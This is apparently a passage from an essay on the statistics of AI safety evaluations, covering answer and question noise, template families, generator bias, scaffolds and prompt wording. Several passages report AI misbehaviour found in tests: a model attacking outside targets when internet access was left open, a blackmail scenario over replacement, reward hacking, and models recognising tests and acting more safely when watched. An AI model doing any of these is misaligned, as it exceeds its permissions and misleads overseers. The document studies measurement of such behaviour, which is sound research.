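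So a fresh question is always at least as useful as another answer to an old one, if it costs no more. Fixed tests run out of fresh questions, a problem that an unlimited supply removes. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that spending the whole budget on new questions stopped reducing error once none were left.

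Miller advises against the alternative of lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. On a true-or-false version of the same example, a temperature of zero eliminates the answer noise but triples the question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, which leaves the total variance unchanged.

In safety tests, question noise is probably a large part of the total. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), each model answered each prompt three times. There were no failures in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, while a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures, and several failed all three times. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, agreed with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. These models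 behave more like the second imaginary model than the first. Their scores depend heavily on whether a test happens to include the few prompts a model fails, and new prompts reduce that luck while repeated answers don't.

Whether question noise counts as error depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, separates two claims. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, and only answer noise affects it. "Generalized accuracy" is how well the model would do on the wider population of similar questions, and both kinds of noise affect it. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Somebody who generates fresh items for every test is interested in generalized accuracy.

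### Why models should answer the same questions

A residualized safety score is a comparison between models, so the error that matters most is the error in the difference between two scores. Suppose one student scored 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's. Last year's exam may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, the ten-point gap is much better evidence. For two models A and B, the variance of the difference on a single question is

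V(A − B) = V(A) + V(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when both models tend to score low on the same questions, and zero when each model gets its own questions. Using the same questions for both is called a paired comparison. In another of Miller's examples, with no answer noise and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, pairing reduces the variance by a third. A test then needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. By the same formula, a test with separate questions would need about 1,450 for each model.

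Sida Wang (2025) measured how much this matters in practice in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Wang collected question-by-question results from many tests, mostly of maths and programming, and compared every model with every other, more than 100,000 pairs. Some tests had several answers from each model to the same question, which let Wang separate the two kinds of noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, each model answered each problem about 1,000 times.

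When two models answered the same questions once each, the standard error of the difference between their scores was about the same as that of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). When the models answer separate sets of questions, it is √2 times as large. For two models that are right about 90% of the time on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.95 points with the same questions and 1.3 points with separate ones.

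The study also found that in paired comparisons answer noise is usually larger than question noise. On MATH500 the standard error from questions was typically less than half of that from answers. Today's models learn from similar data by similar methods, so they find many of the same questions hard, and pairing cancels that shared difficulty. It can't cancel the randomness in each model's answers. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows the combined effect for typical pairs of models that solve about half of the problems:

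| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The unpaired rows show the precision that two separate sets of 164 questions would give. Reducing the 11 points to between 2 and 4 with separate fresh questions alone would require each model to answer about 1,200 to 5,000 questions, roughly 8 to 30 times as many.

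These results slightly weaken the case for unlimited items. If paired answer variance is four times the question variance, collecting ten answers to each question reduces the error variance by 72%, while using ten times as many questions reduces it by 90%. A developer with an old fixed test and some computing time can therefore get most of the benefit by repeating the test.

A developer may want new questions for each new model, in case the old ones have leaked into its training data. But if the spring and autumn models get different questions, the comparison between them is unpaired and therefore less precise. The developer can avoid this by giving one fresh batch to every model, which means retesting the older models each time. Otherwise it needs about twice as many questions for the same precision, or many more if it also averages repeated answers. With a truly unlimited supply, the extra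 questions only add expense.

It is unclear how far the findings apply to safety. All of Wang's data came from tests with right and wrong answers, and the balance between the two kinds of noise depended on settings. On CRUXEval, a programming test, answer noise was larger than question noise at a high temperature but smaller at a low one. Two models with different safety training may also fail on quite different prompts, which would make pairing less useful.

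### What the arithmetic assumes

The square-root law holds if the items are independent and come from the population the tester cares about, and if the testing condition makes no difference. Independence can fail badly when items share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that a score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

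Tests of Astra show how the other two assumptions can fail. In one, OpenAI planted two vulnerable services near some extremely hard security challenges to see whether the model would attack them to cheat. Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this was limited evidence about other tasks, and more runs against the same two services wouldn't change that. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour strong evidence about the model's alignment. Runs in which a model's reasoning mentions a possible test may not come from the same population as its ordinary work, however many there are.

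The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. The standard errors are about 1.5 and 0.3 percentage points, and a hundred times as many runs would make both ten times smaller. The extra runs would not remove the gap between the two rates, and a tester who used only one set of instructions would not know about it.

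## Fresh items that share a source

A tester who needs 10,000 new safety questions will have a program or a language model produce them, usually from a much smaller number of starting points. Questions with the same starting point tend to resemble each other, but the square-root law assumes they are unrelated.

### How testers produce new items

One common method is to turn an existing question into a template. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this with 100 school maths problems from GSM8K, a standard set. They replaced the names and numbers in each problem with variables, gave each variable a range of values, and added conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. A program then generated 50 versions of each problem. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, extended the method to 15 languages and noted that a single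 template can yield millions of versions.

Testers can also ask language models to write the questions. Zheng and Liu (2026), in *BenchBench*, condensed existing benchmarks into short descriptions of their subjects and had several models write new questions from those descriptions. Filtering left about 15,000 of the 16,700 questions.

Safety tests often need whole scenarios, and Anthropic has released two open-source tools that generate them. In one of them, Petri, the tester gives an "auditor" model a seed instruction describing a kind of situation. The auditor then plays the user and the surrounding software over many turns and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. Petri 2.0 came with 181 seed instructions, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). *AuditBench* (2026) used each of 106 seeds three times, so its roughly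 318 transcripts per model came from 106 situations.

The other tool is Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A researcher defines a behaviour, one model writes scenarios that might bring it out, and another acts them out with the tested model. A diversity setting controls how many of the scenarios are distinct. At a setting of 0.2, a suite of 50 consists of ten scenarios and four altered copies of each.

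Items that share a source form a family. Suppose a template puts a model in charge of a company's email, where it learns that a manager plans to replace it. Changing the manager's name and the company's product makes a new item, but the model faces the same choice. If it blackmails the manager in one version, it will probably do so in many others.

### The effective number of items

Let σ² be the variance of the mark on one item, and r the correlation between the marks on two items from the same family. A test has n items in families of m, and items from different families are independent. Each item has m − 1 relatives, and each of these pairings adds a covariance of rσ² to the variance of the total:

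V(total) = nσ² + n(m − 1)rσ²

The score is the total divided by n, so its variance is

V(score) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

With independent items it would be σ²/n. The n related items are therefore as good as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Survey statisticians call the divisor the design effect. Suppose a tester generates 10,000 items from 20 templates, so m is 500, and r is 0.1. The divisor is then 1 + 499 × 0.1, or 50.9, and the 10,000 items are worth about 196 independent ones. As m grows, the effective number approaches the number of templates divided by r, which is 200 here, so unlimited further items from these templates would add the equivalent of about four independent items.

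Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the score much less precise. For a model that is safe 90% of the time, it means the safe rate varies between templates with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. The standard error of the score is then 2.1 points, compared with 0.3 for 10,000 independent items.

| Families | Items in each | Total items | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.75 |
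|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 71 | 25 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 | 27 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 200 | 27 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 1,695 | 265 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 7,143 | 2,500 |

The pupils in a class are a family in the same sense. In the invented teacher example, class shocks had a variance of 0.0064 and pupil noise 0.25, so two classmates' errors have a correlation of about 0.025. A class of 25 therefore gives as much information as about 16 independent pupils, and a class of unlimited size as much as about 40. An elementary teacher usually gets only one class a year, but a tester can write more templates.

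If a new template costs F times as much as another item from an existing template, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to take about √(F(1 − r)/r) items from each template. When F is 100, that is 30 items if r is 0.1 but only about six if r is 0.75.

Related items also weaken the evidence from a test with no failures. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 independent prompts without a failure, according to the calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, exceeds that number. But if its requests came in families of five with r at 0.2, they would provide only as much evidence as about 289 independent requests, which is slightly too few.

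### How alike the relatives are

Existing benchmarks contain families too, and Miller recommends a clustered standard error for them. It starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for relatives:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks on two different items from the same family, s̄ is the average mark, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If marks within a family tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Squaring the ratio between them gives the design effect, which is then used to calculate the effective number.

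| Benchmark | What relatives share | Questions | Families | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a passage of text | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | a maths problem, in different languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | a passage of text | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

Items made from the same template can be more closely related than items that share a passage. Enevoldsen and colleagues gave models 20 versions of each of 100 maths templates. Differences between templates made up 93% of the error variance in a model's score, which implies an r of about 0.4. The standard error was 2.29 points. Unlimited more versions of the same templates would have reduced it by at most 3.4%, while halving it would have taken about 400 templates.

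Other estimates are higher. Qiu found within-template correlations of 0.74 to 0.84 for a small maths model, partly because averaging many answers to each problem removed most of the answer noise and made the versions look more alike. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per maintenance rule, the correlation averaged 0.90. Its roughly 5,000 questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. The margin of error for a model scoring 75% was therefore 7.5 points instead of 1.2, and the three leading models were statistically indistinguishable.

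Items from some sources are much less correlated with each other. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming tasks from 12 software projects, and Qiu found a typical correlation of only 0.034 between tasks from the same project. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

These correlations help explain a well-known result from 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues arranged their maths problems into 50 sets of 100, with one version of every template in each set. One model's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and another's were about 15 points apart. If a model is right 80% of the time, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 independent questions would typically differ by about 18 points, so these gaps are not by themselves evidence of the fragile reasoning that many readers inferred. The observed gaps were smaller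 than 18 points, as one would expect when every set uses the same templates. They also can't show how much the scores would have changed with 100 different templates.

Items that share a source aren't identical, though. *VAR-MATH* (2025) gave credit for a problem only if a model solved every version of it, and one small model's score on a set of competition problems fell from 78.6 to 54.9. Some fall is inevitable under that rule, because a model that gets any version wrong loses credit for the whole problem. Still, extra versions help show how consistent a model is.

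A test with very few families also can't be used to measure its own error. Qiu checked how often 95% error bars contained the true score when the calculation accounted for families. The bars contained it 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one project. A single project can't show how much projects differ, just as a single class can't show the size of class shocks. To correct this, Qiu took r from earlier results on other questions or other models, which raised the rate to between 93% and 98%.

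Giving every model the same families removes some of this error from comparisons, leaving only the model-by-family interaction to change the ranking. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that the ranking from ten templates had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from all 100. But their models ranged from about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, so most were easy to tell apart. The leading models in *DiagnosticIQ* were much closer, and a paired rule-by-rule comparison did not separate them.

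### Families and redundancy in safety tests

All those figures come from tests of maths, reading, programming and technical knowledge. The evidence for safety tests is less direct. Gupta and colleagues made five versions of each of ten Bloom scenarios and scored how strongly the behaviour appeared on a scale of 1 to 10. In some scenarios all the versions scored high, in others they all scored low, and scores varied most in the scenarios between. The scale forces some of this pattern, because an average near either end leaves little room for variation. Even so, a sizeable r would produce this mix of scenarios whose versions consistently succeed and scenarios whose versions consistently fail.

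Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied redundancy in six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Item response theory estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 questions, 38 questions picked at random ranked ten held-out models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with an average correlation of 0.93. When a program chose each next question based on the model's earlier answers, six questions were enough for an average correlation of 0.91.

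The researchers conclude that the questions are highly redundant, which is true for ranking these models. But r need not be high, because a few independent questions can also rank models that differ a lot. If true safe rates averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 20 points, 38 independent questions would give a correlation of about 0.94. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, where 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, it took 260 random questions to reach 0.96. Even at a correlation of 0.93, models with similar scores can swap ranks.

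Separate benchmarks can also overlap. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between models' safety scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests. A tester who adds one to the other mostly gives more weight to refusing such requests.

### When the generator changes

A tester can write new templates or seeds, but if the same model turns them all into scenarios, the families may share that model's habits. With h generators, g families and n items, and setting aside other sources of error,

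V(score) = V(generator)/h + V(family)/g + V(remainder)/n

New items reduce the last term, and new families reduce the middle one. If h is 1, neither affects the first.

Gupta and colleagues had four models write 100 political questions each for a test of political bias. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral, Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than the others, and Kimi K2 wrote many more with a conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. A tested model could easily look more biased on one set than on another, but the experiment analysed only the questions.

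They also kept the scenarios fixed and changed the model that acted them out. For three unusual behaviours, they compared ordinary Claude models with versions instructed to show the behaviour. One of the behaviours was growing steadily more cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, the two versions differed by only about one point on the 10-point scale, compared with about six when other models did. In another experiment, Bloom ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves as judges. Changing how much reasoning the generator used altered the ranking considerably. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement across four levels of reasoning was 0.38, too low to distinguish from chance with so few models. Sonnet 4.5 still ranked as the least biased almost every time.

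Petri scores are sensitive to the material the auditor is given. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds on impossible tasks. Giving the auditor a real codebase to draw on lowered the average score for one pairing of auditor and tested model from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10. Giving it transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark raised the score for one pairing from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that rise, so the auditor may have learned more about how to set up the situation than about the model.

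Each average came from about 20 conversations. Using 2,000 would make the averages more precise, but the gap between 4.8 and 1.3 is far too large to be mainly sampling error. The researchers found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests, so the sensitivity may depend on the behaviour.

### Scenarios that models recognise as tests

Related items make a score vary more than the number of items suggests. A bias that the items share can also make the score wrong even when it is steady. *SHELF* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers used a model to write new versions of two reading tests. The new questions met the original guidelines, but models scored higher on them than on the human-written ones.

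In safety testing, the more serious worry is that generated scenarios look artificial and that models behave better when they notice. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations but in only 1% of scenarios it recognises as tests, and it recognises half of a generator's scenarios. As the number of scenarios grows, the error bars shrink, but the model's measured rate settles at 3% instead of the true 5%.

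Recognition of tests is common in some models and rare in others. Gupta and colleagues had a judge look for unprompted remarks about being tested, or doubts about the scenario, in four Bloom benchmarks covering 16 models. Such comments recurred only in Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and in Grok 4. In Apollo Research's runs, the newer GPT-6 Astra also often mentioned a possible test. These counts may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore asks models directly whether transcripts come from tests or real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use.

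Uneven recognition of tests can change a ranking as well as the average score. When Gupta and colleagues removed the Sonnet 4.5 conversations that the judge had marked as unrealistic, invalid or recognised as tests, the measured rate of self-favouring rose slightly. The rise is consistent with recognition affecting scores, but the removed conversations may have differed in other ways too.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect the problem from the answers alone. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for unusual patterns of safe and unsafe answers. The method flagged more than 90% of runs in which a model was extra cautious only on selected questions, but only 35% of runs in which it was cautious throughout. A model that is careful on every test item looks much like a safer model. The method also flagged 10% of ordinary models.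 Comparing a model's score with an earlier one caught 84% of the consistently cautious runs, but this requires an earlier score that the tester can trust.

### Widening the pool

Developers of generated tests could reasonably reply that they can use several generators, start from material that people wrote, and sample from real use. *DevBench* (2026), a test of code generation, did much of this. Its categories came from records of how developers use such tools, and models from three companies each wrote about 600 of its 1,800 tasks. The tested models' rankings on the three subsets correlated at 0.91 or higher, and the researchers found no sign that models did better on tasks from their own family. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models handle clashes between social roles, got very similar rankings on a subset of models when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the generator.

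Good examples can help too, even when a model wrote them. Gupta and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate four example conversations modelled on an existing Anthropic test of self-favouring. With these examples, Bloom reproduced that test's ranking of four Claude models. So a ranking can stay the same when the generator changes, at least when the instructions are specific and the models differ enough.

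However, the items must really differ from one another. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* used 12 Petri seeds suited to coding agents and added 12 rephrased versions to depend less on exact wording. If each seed had a correlation of 0.8 with its rephrasing, the 24 would be worth about 13 independent items. By the same formula, if any two items from one generator had a correlation of 0.005, unlimited items from that generator would be worth 200 independent ones, and unlimited items from three unrelated generators would be worth 600. That total would be lower if the generators had learned from similar data.

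Tasks sampled from real use, such as the past coding tasks in OpenAI's test of Astra, are much less artificial, but they still come in families because one person or project supplies many of them. At the SWE-bench correlation of 0.034, unlimited tasks from 12 projects would give only as much precision as about 350 independent tasks. More projects would raise that limit.

Real use is less helpful for testing the most dangerous behaviour. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet. Testers have no records of such tasks to sample, so they have to invent them. A model that knows roughly where it is deployed could then reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details are.

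## Prompt wording, answer format and scaffold

A tester usually uses the same prompt template, answer format and scaffold for every item in a run. The scaffold is the software around the model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. A template that happens to suit a model raises its results on all 10,000 questions at once, much as a barking dog on test day disturbs every pupil in a class.

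The formula for ranking error therefore divides the model-by-condition variance by the number of conditions, not by the number of items. Suppose the choice of template shifts a model's score relative to other models with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the model gives safe answers about 90% of the time. With 100 items and one template, chance variation in the items has a standard deviation of another 3 points, for a total error of about 4.2. With 10,000 items and one template, the error is still 3.0. With 900 items split evenly over nine templates, the error falls to 1.4, with 9,100 fewer answers than in the previous case. The size of this benefit depends on how much conditions shift the relative scores of real models.

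### One set of questions, four scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks totaling 2,617 items. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A sycophancy set tests whether models agree with the user's stated views, and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench checks whether they refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

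Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the results. After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored evaluations.

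Pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by only 0.8 points, but map-reduce lowered it by 7.3, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. An equal loss for every model would not have affected the ranking, but the actual changes were very uneven:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Safe answers, map-reduce | Non-sycophantic, direct | Non-sycophantic, map-reduce |
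|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% | 11.0% | 29.8% |

The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, had no usable sycophancy data and stayed at about 90% on the other three benchmarks.

On the sycophancy questions, Opus scored 16.8 points lower under map-reduce than when answering directly, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The pooled change was 0.4 points, so anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that map-reduce had no effect. Each score rests on about 500 items and has a standard error of around two points. A hundred times as many items would reduce that error to 0.2, but Opus would probably still be the best of the five models when answering directly and only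 about average under map-reduce.

Much of the map-reduce loss probably comes from missing answer options rather than from the models' values. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left the options out of the sub-questions. Gringras recorded the calls in 150 map-reduce runs and found option markers in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in no more than five of the inputs to any one worker position. Putting the options back into every worker's prompt, for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. In a small trial on 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's version of map-reduce and 4 with the version in LangChain, an open-source toolkit whose map-reduce workers receive the original question.

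The instructions inside a scaffold also affect accuracy. The multi-agent critic checks for bias, among other things, and it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how insistently the prompts asked the model to check for bias. The most insistent version lowered BBQ accuracy by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Models had started to answer "unknown" even when the passage gave the answer.

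Two features of the study limit how far its numbers apply elsewhere. Gringras built simple versions of the scaffolds, so the losses might be different in a commercial product. Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, built most of the study's software. Excluding that model's results reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

### Multiple choice against open answers

Gringras also gave five of the models 220 questions in two formats, once with answer options and once without.

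| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A lenient judge could have produced part of these differences of about 5 to 20 points, because an AI judge graded the open-ended answers while a program read the chosen letter from the multiple-choice ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the whole measuring procedure and does not claim that the models became safer. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient grading, but 30 is too few to rule it out. The fall on MMLU is evidence against a judge that was equally lenient on every benchmark, but the judge's instructions differed between benchmarks, so its leniency could have differed too.

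The format also affected some models much more than others. On sycophancy, Opus rose from 42.1% with answer options to 75.0% without them, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%. As a result, GPT-5.2 scored highest of the five models with options, but Opus scored highest without them. This comparison used only 70 sycophancy questions. On the 500 multiple-choice questions in the main study, Opus beat GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2's lead in the smaller set may well have been luck, which more items would correct. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 30-point difference in how much the two models' scores changed between formats.

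### What the reliability figure rests on

Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient (G) to find out whether a model's overall safety score would hold up under other scaffolds and other benchmarks. G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is wide because the calculation uses only five models; Gemini was excluded because it had no sycophancy data. Gringras computed the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from those five, with repeats allowed, so the result changes a lot depending on whether Opus is drawn three times or not at all. G was 0.37 in an analysis with all six models and 0.58 in one without the sycophancy benchmark. Nobody knows whether this composite score is reliable, which is reason enough not to base a release decision on it.

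Gringras projected that using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks instead of four of each would raise G from 0.25 to 0.51. If the benchmarks caused all the error, tripling them alone would raise G to 0.50, so scaffolds are probably a minor part of the problem. The larger part is that models do well on one kind of safety and badly on another, which matters less for a score that covers a single behaviour. The benchmarks already average about 650 items each, and by a rough calculation an unlimited supply of items would raise G only to about 0.26.

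In the study, the interaction between model and scaffold was about a third as large as the differences between models, which the test is supposed to detect. The interaction explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between models explained 1.5%. The choice of scaffold itself explained another 0.5%. These shares are small partly because each outcome is a single answer, and about 78% of the variance in single answers is left over within each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. Most of that leftover variance averages out over a long test, but adding items does not average out the interaction.

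### Scaffolds in tests of agents

For AI agents, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out directly what an unlimited supply of tasks would achieve. If s is the number of scaffolds in which every model runs, the reliability of the model ranking approaches

V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/s)

as the number of tasks grows. They applied this to nine benchmarks from a public leaderboard, all of them tests of ability rather than safety. The reliability of the model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited tasks of the same kind would have added at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing with 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

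They also estimated how closely rankings of the same models would match under two different scaffolds. The estimate, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web. The second estimate could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

The same leaderboards ranked complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. A company choosing a finished product can therefore trust the ranking much more, since it's buying the scaffold too. The low figures apply to claims about the model itself, which include most residualized safety scores.

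Other data make scaffolds look less important. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) found that, among coding agents whose models and scaffolds had been tried in several combinations, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. On these figures, unlimited tasks would give a reliability of 0.94 (81/86) if all the models ran in one scaffold, and 0.81 if each ran in a different one, as can happen when developers test their own models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as that of scaffold effects. But that analysis compares averages, so it can't show whether scaffolds change the order of models.

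A likely reason for the disagreement is that some leaderboards mix strong and weak models, which almost any scaffold will rank correctly. Small tests can also exaggerate the scaffold's effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 tasks. A single model's score varied by as much as four tasks, and the order of the models changed, but several of the gaps between models were only one task, so more tasks would have helped.

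### The dispute over prompt wording

Researchers disagree much more about wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed popular capability benchmarks in ways that should not affect the right answer. They added typos and extra spaces, split words, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, added personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrased the questions. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. The most harmful padding lowered the small Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points but Opus's by only 1.9. Paraphrasing was nearly harmless for every model except GPT-5.

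A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models (models anyone can download) in 63% of cases. That count includes swaps between almost equal models, so it somewhat overstates the problem. But when the prompt had no worked examples, adding quotation marks or blank lines lowered the average rank correlation with the original order to between 0.63 and 0.67, whereas a single swap of neighbouring models would lower it only to 0.94.

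Romanou and colleagues also separated the variance in each model's marks that came from some questions being consistently harder than others from the variance that came from the same question getting different marks under different versions of the prompt. The prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of the prompt from randomness in the answers.

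The variance split also exaggerates the threat that prompt wording poses to a long test. Suppose a rewording changes 10% of a model's marks, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The prompt part of the variance is then substantial, but the score stays the same. Such changes cancel more closely as the number of items grows. Wording still distorts the score of a long test when it shifts a model's average, and the ranking results are better evidence of that than the split.

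Some published figures are far higher. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports an average gap of 74.7 points in accuracy between the best and worst valid phrasings, across eight models and three benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a gap of up to 76 points from formatting alone for LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model. Such a gap grows as researchers try more phrasings, so these figures show how badly an unlucky choice can turn out but are a poor guide to the typical error.

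Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from crude scoring. Many older tests search the answer for an exact string, or ignore the written answer and compare the probabilities the model gives to each option. Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 templates on six benchmarks and had an AI judge decide whether each answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this reduced the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across templates from 28 points to 0.5. The average rank correlation between templates, for four open-weight models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, whose ordinary scoring program already recognises equivalent answers, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

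Their evidence supports the argument well for ARC-Challenge but less well for harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, though it reached 0.90 when the researchers included three commercial models. When people graded a sample of the answers, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on only 73% of the questions.

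Vague prompts are another cause. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. On multiple-choice questions, performance varied by 20 to 30% across the minimal prompts but by 2 to 3% across the clear ones. Clear instructions did not help on some other tasks. Adding a few worked examples removed more of the sensitivity. The models tested were small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

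Several studies also find that rewording questions lowers scores but changes rankings little. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, replaced words with synonyms in three benchmarks and tested 23 models. Accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 7.7 points, but the old and new rankings correlated at 0.98. Accuracy fell less on a reading test and a clinical test, but the rankings changed more, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.89. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing lowered scores and mostly preserved the order. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, the choice of prompt changed a typical model's overall score by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst of 15 models, though models in the crowded middle of the ranking still moved several places.

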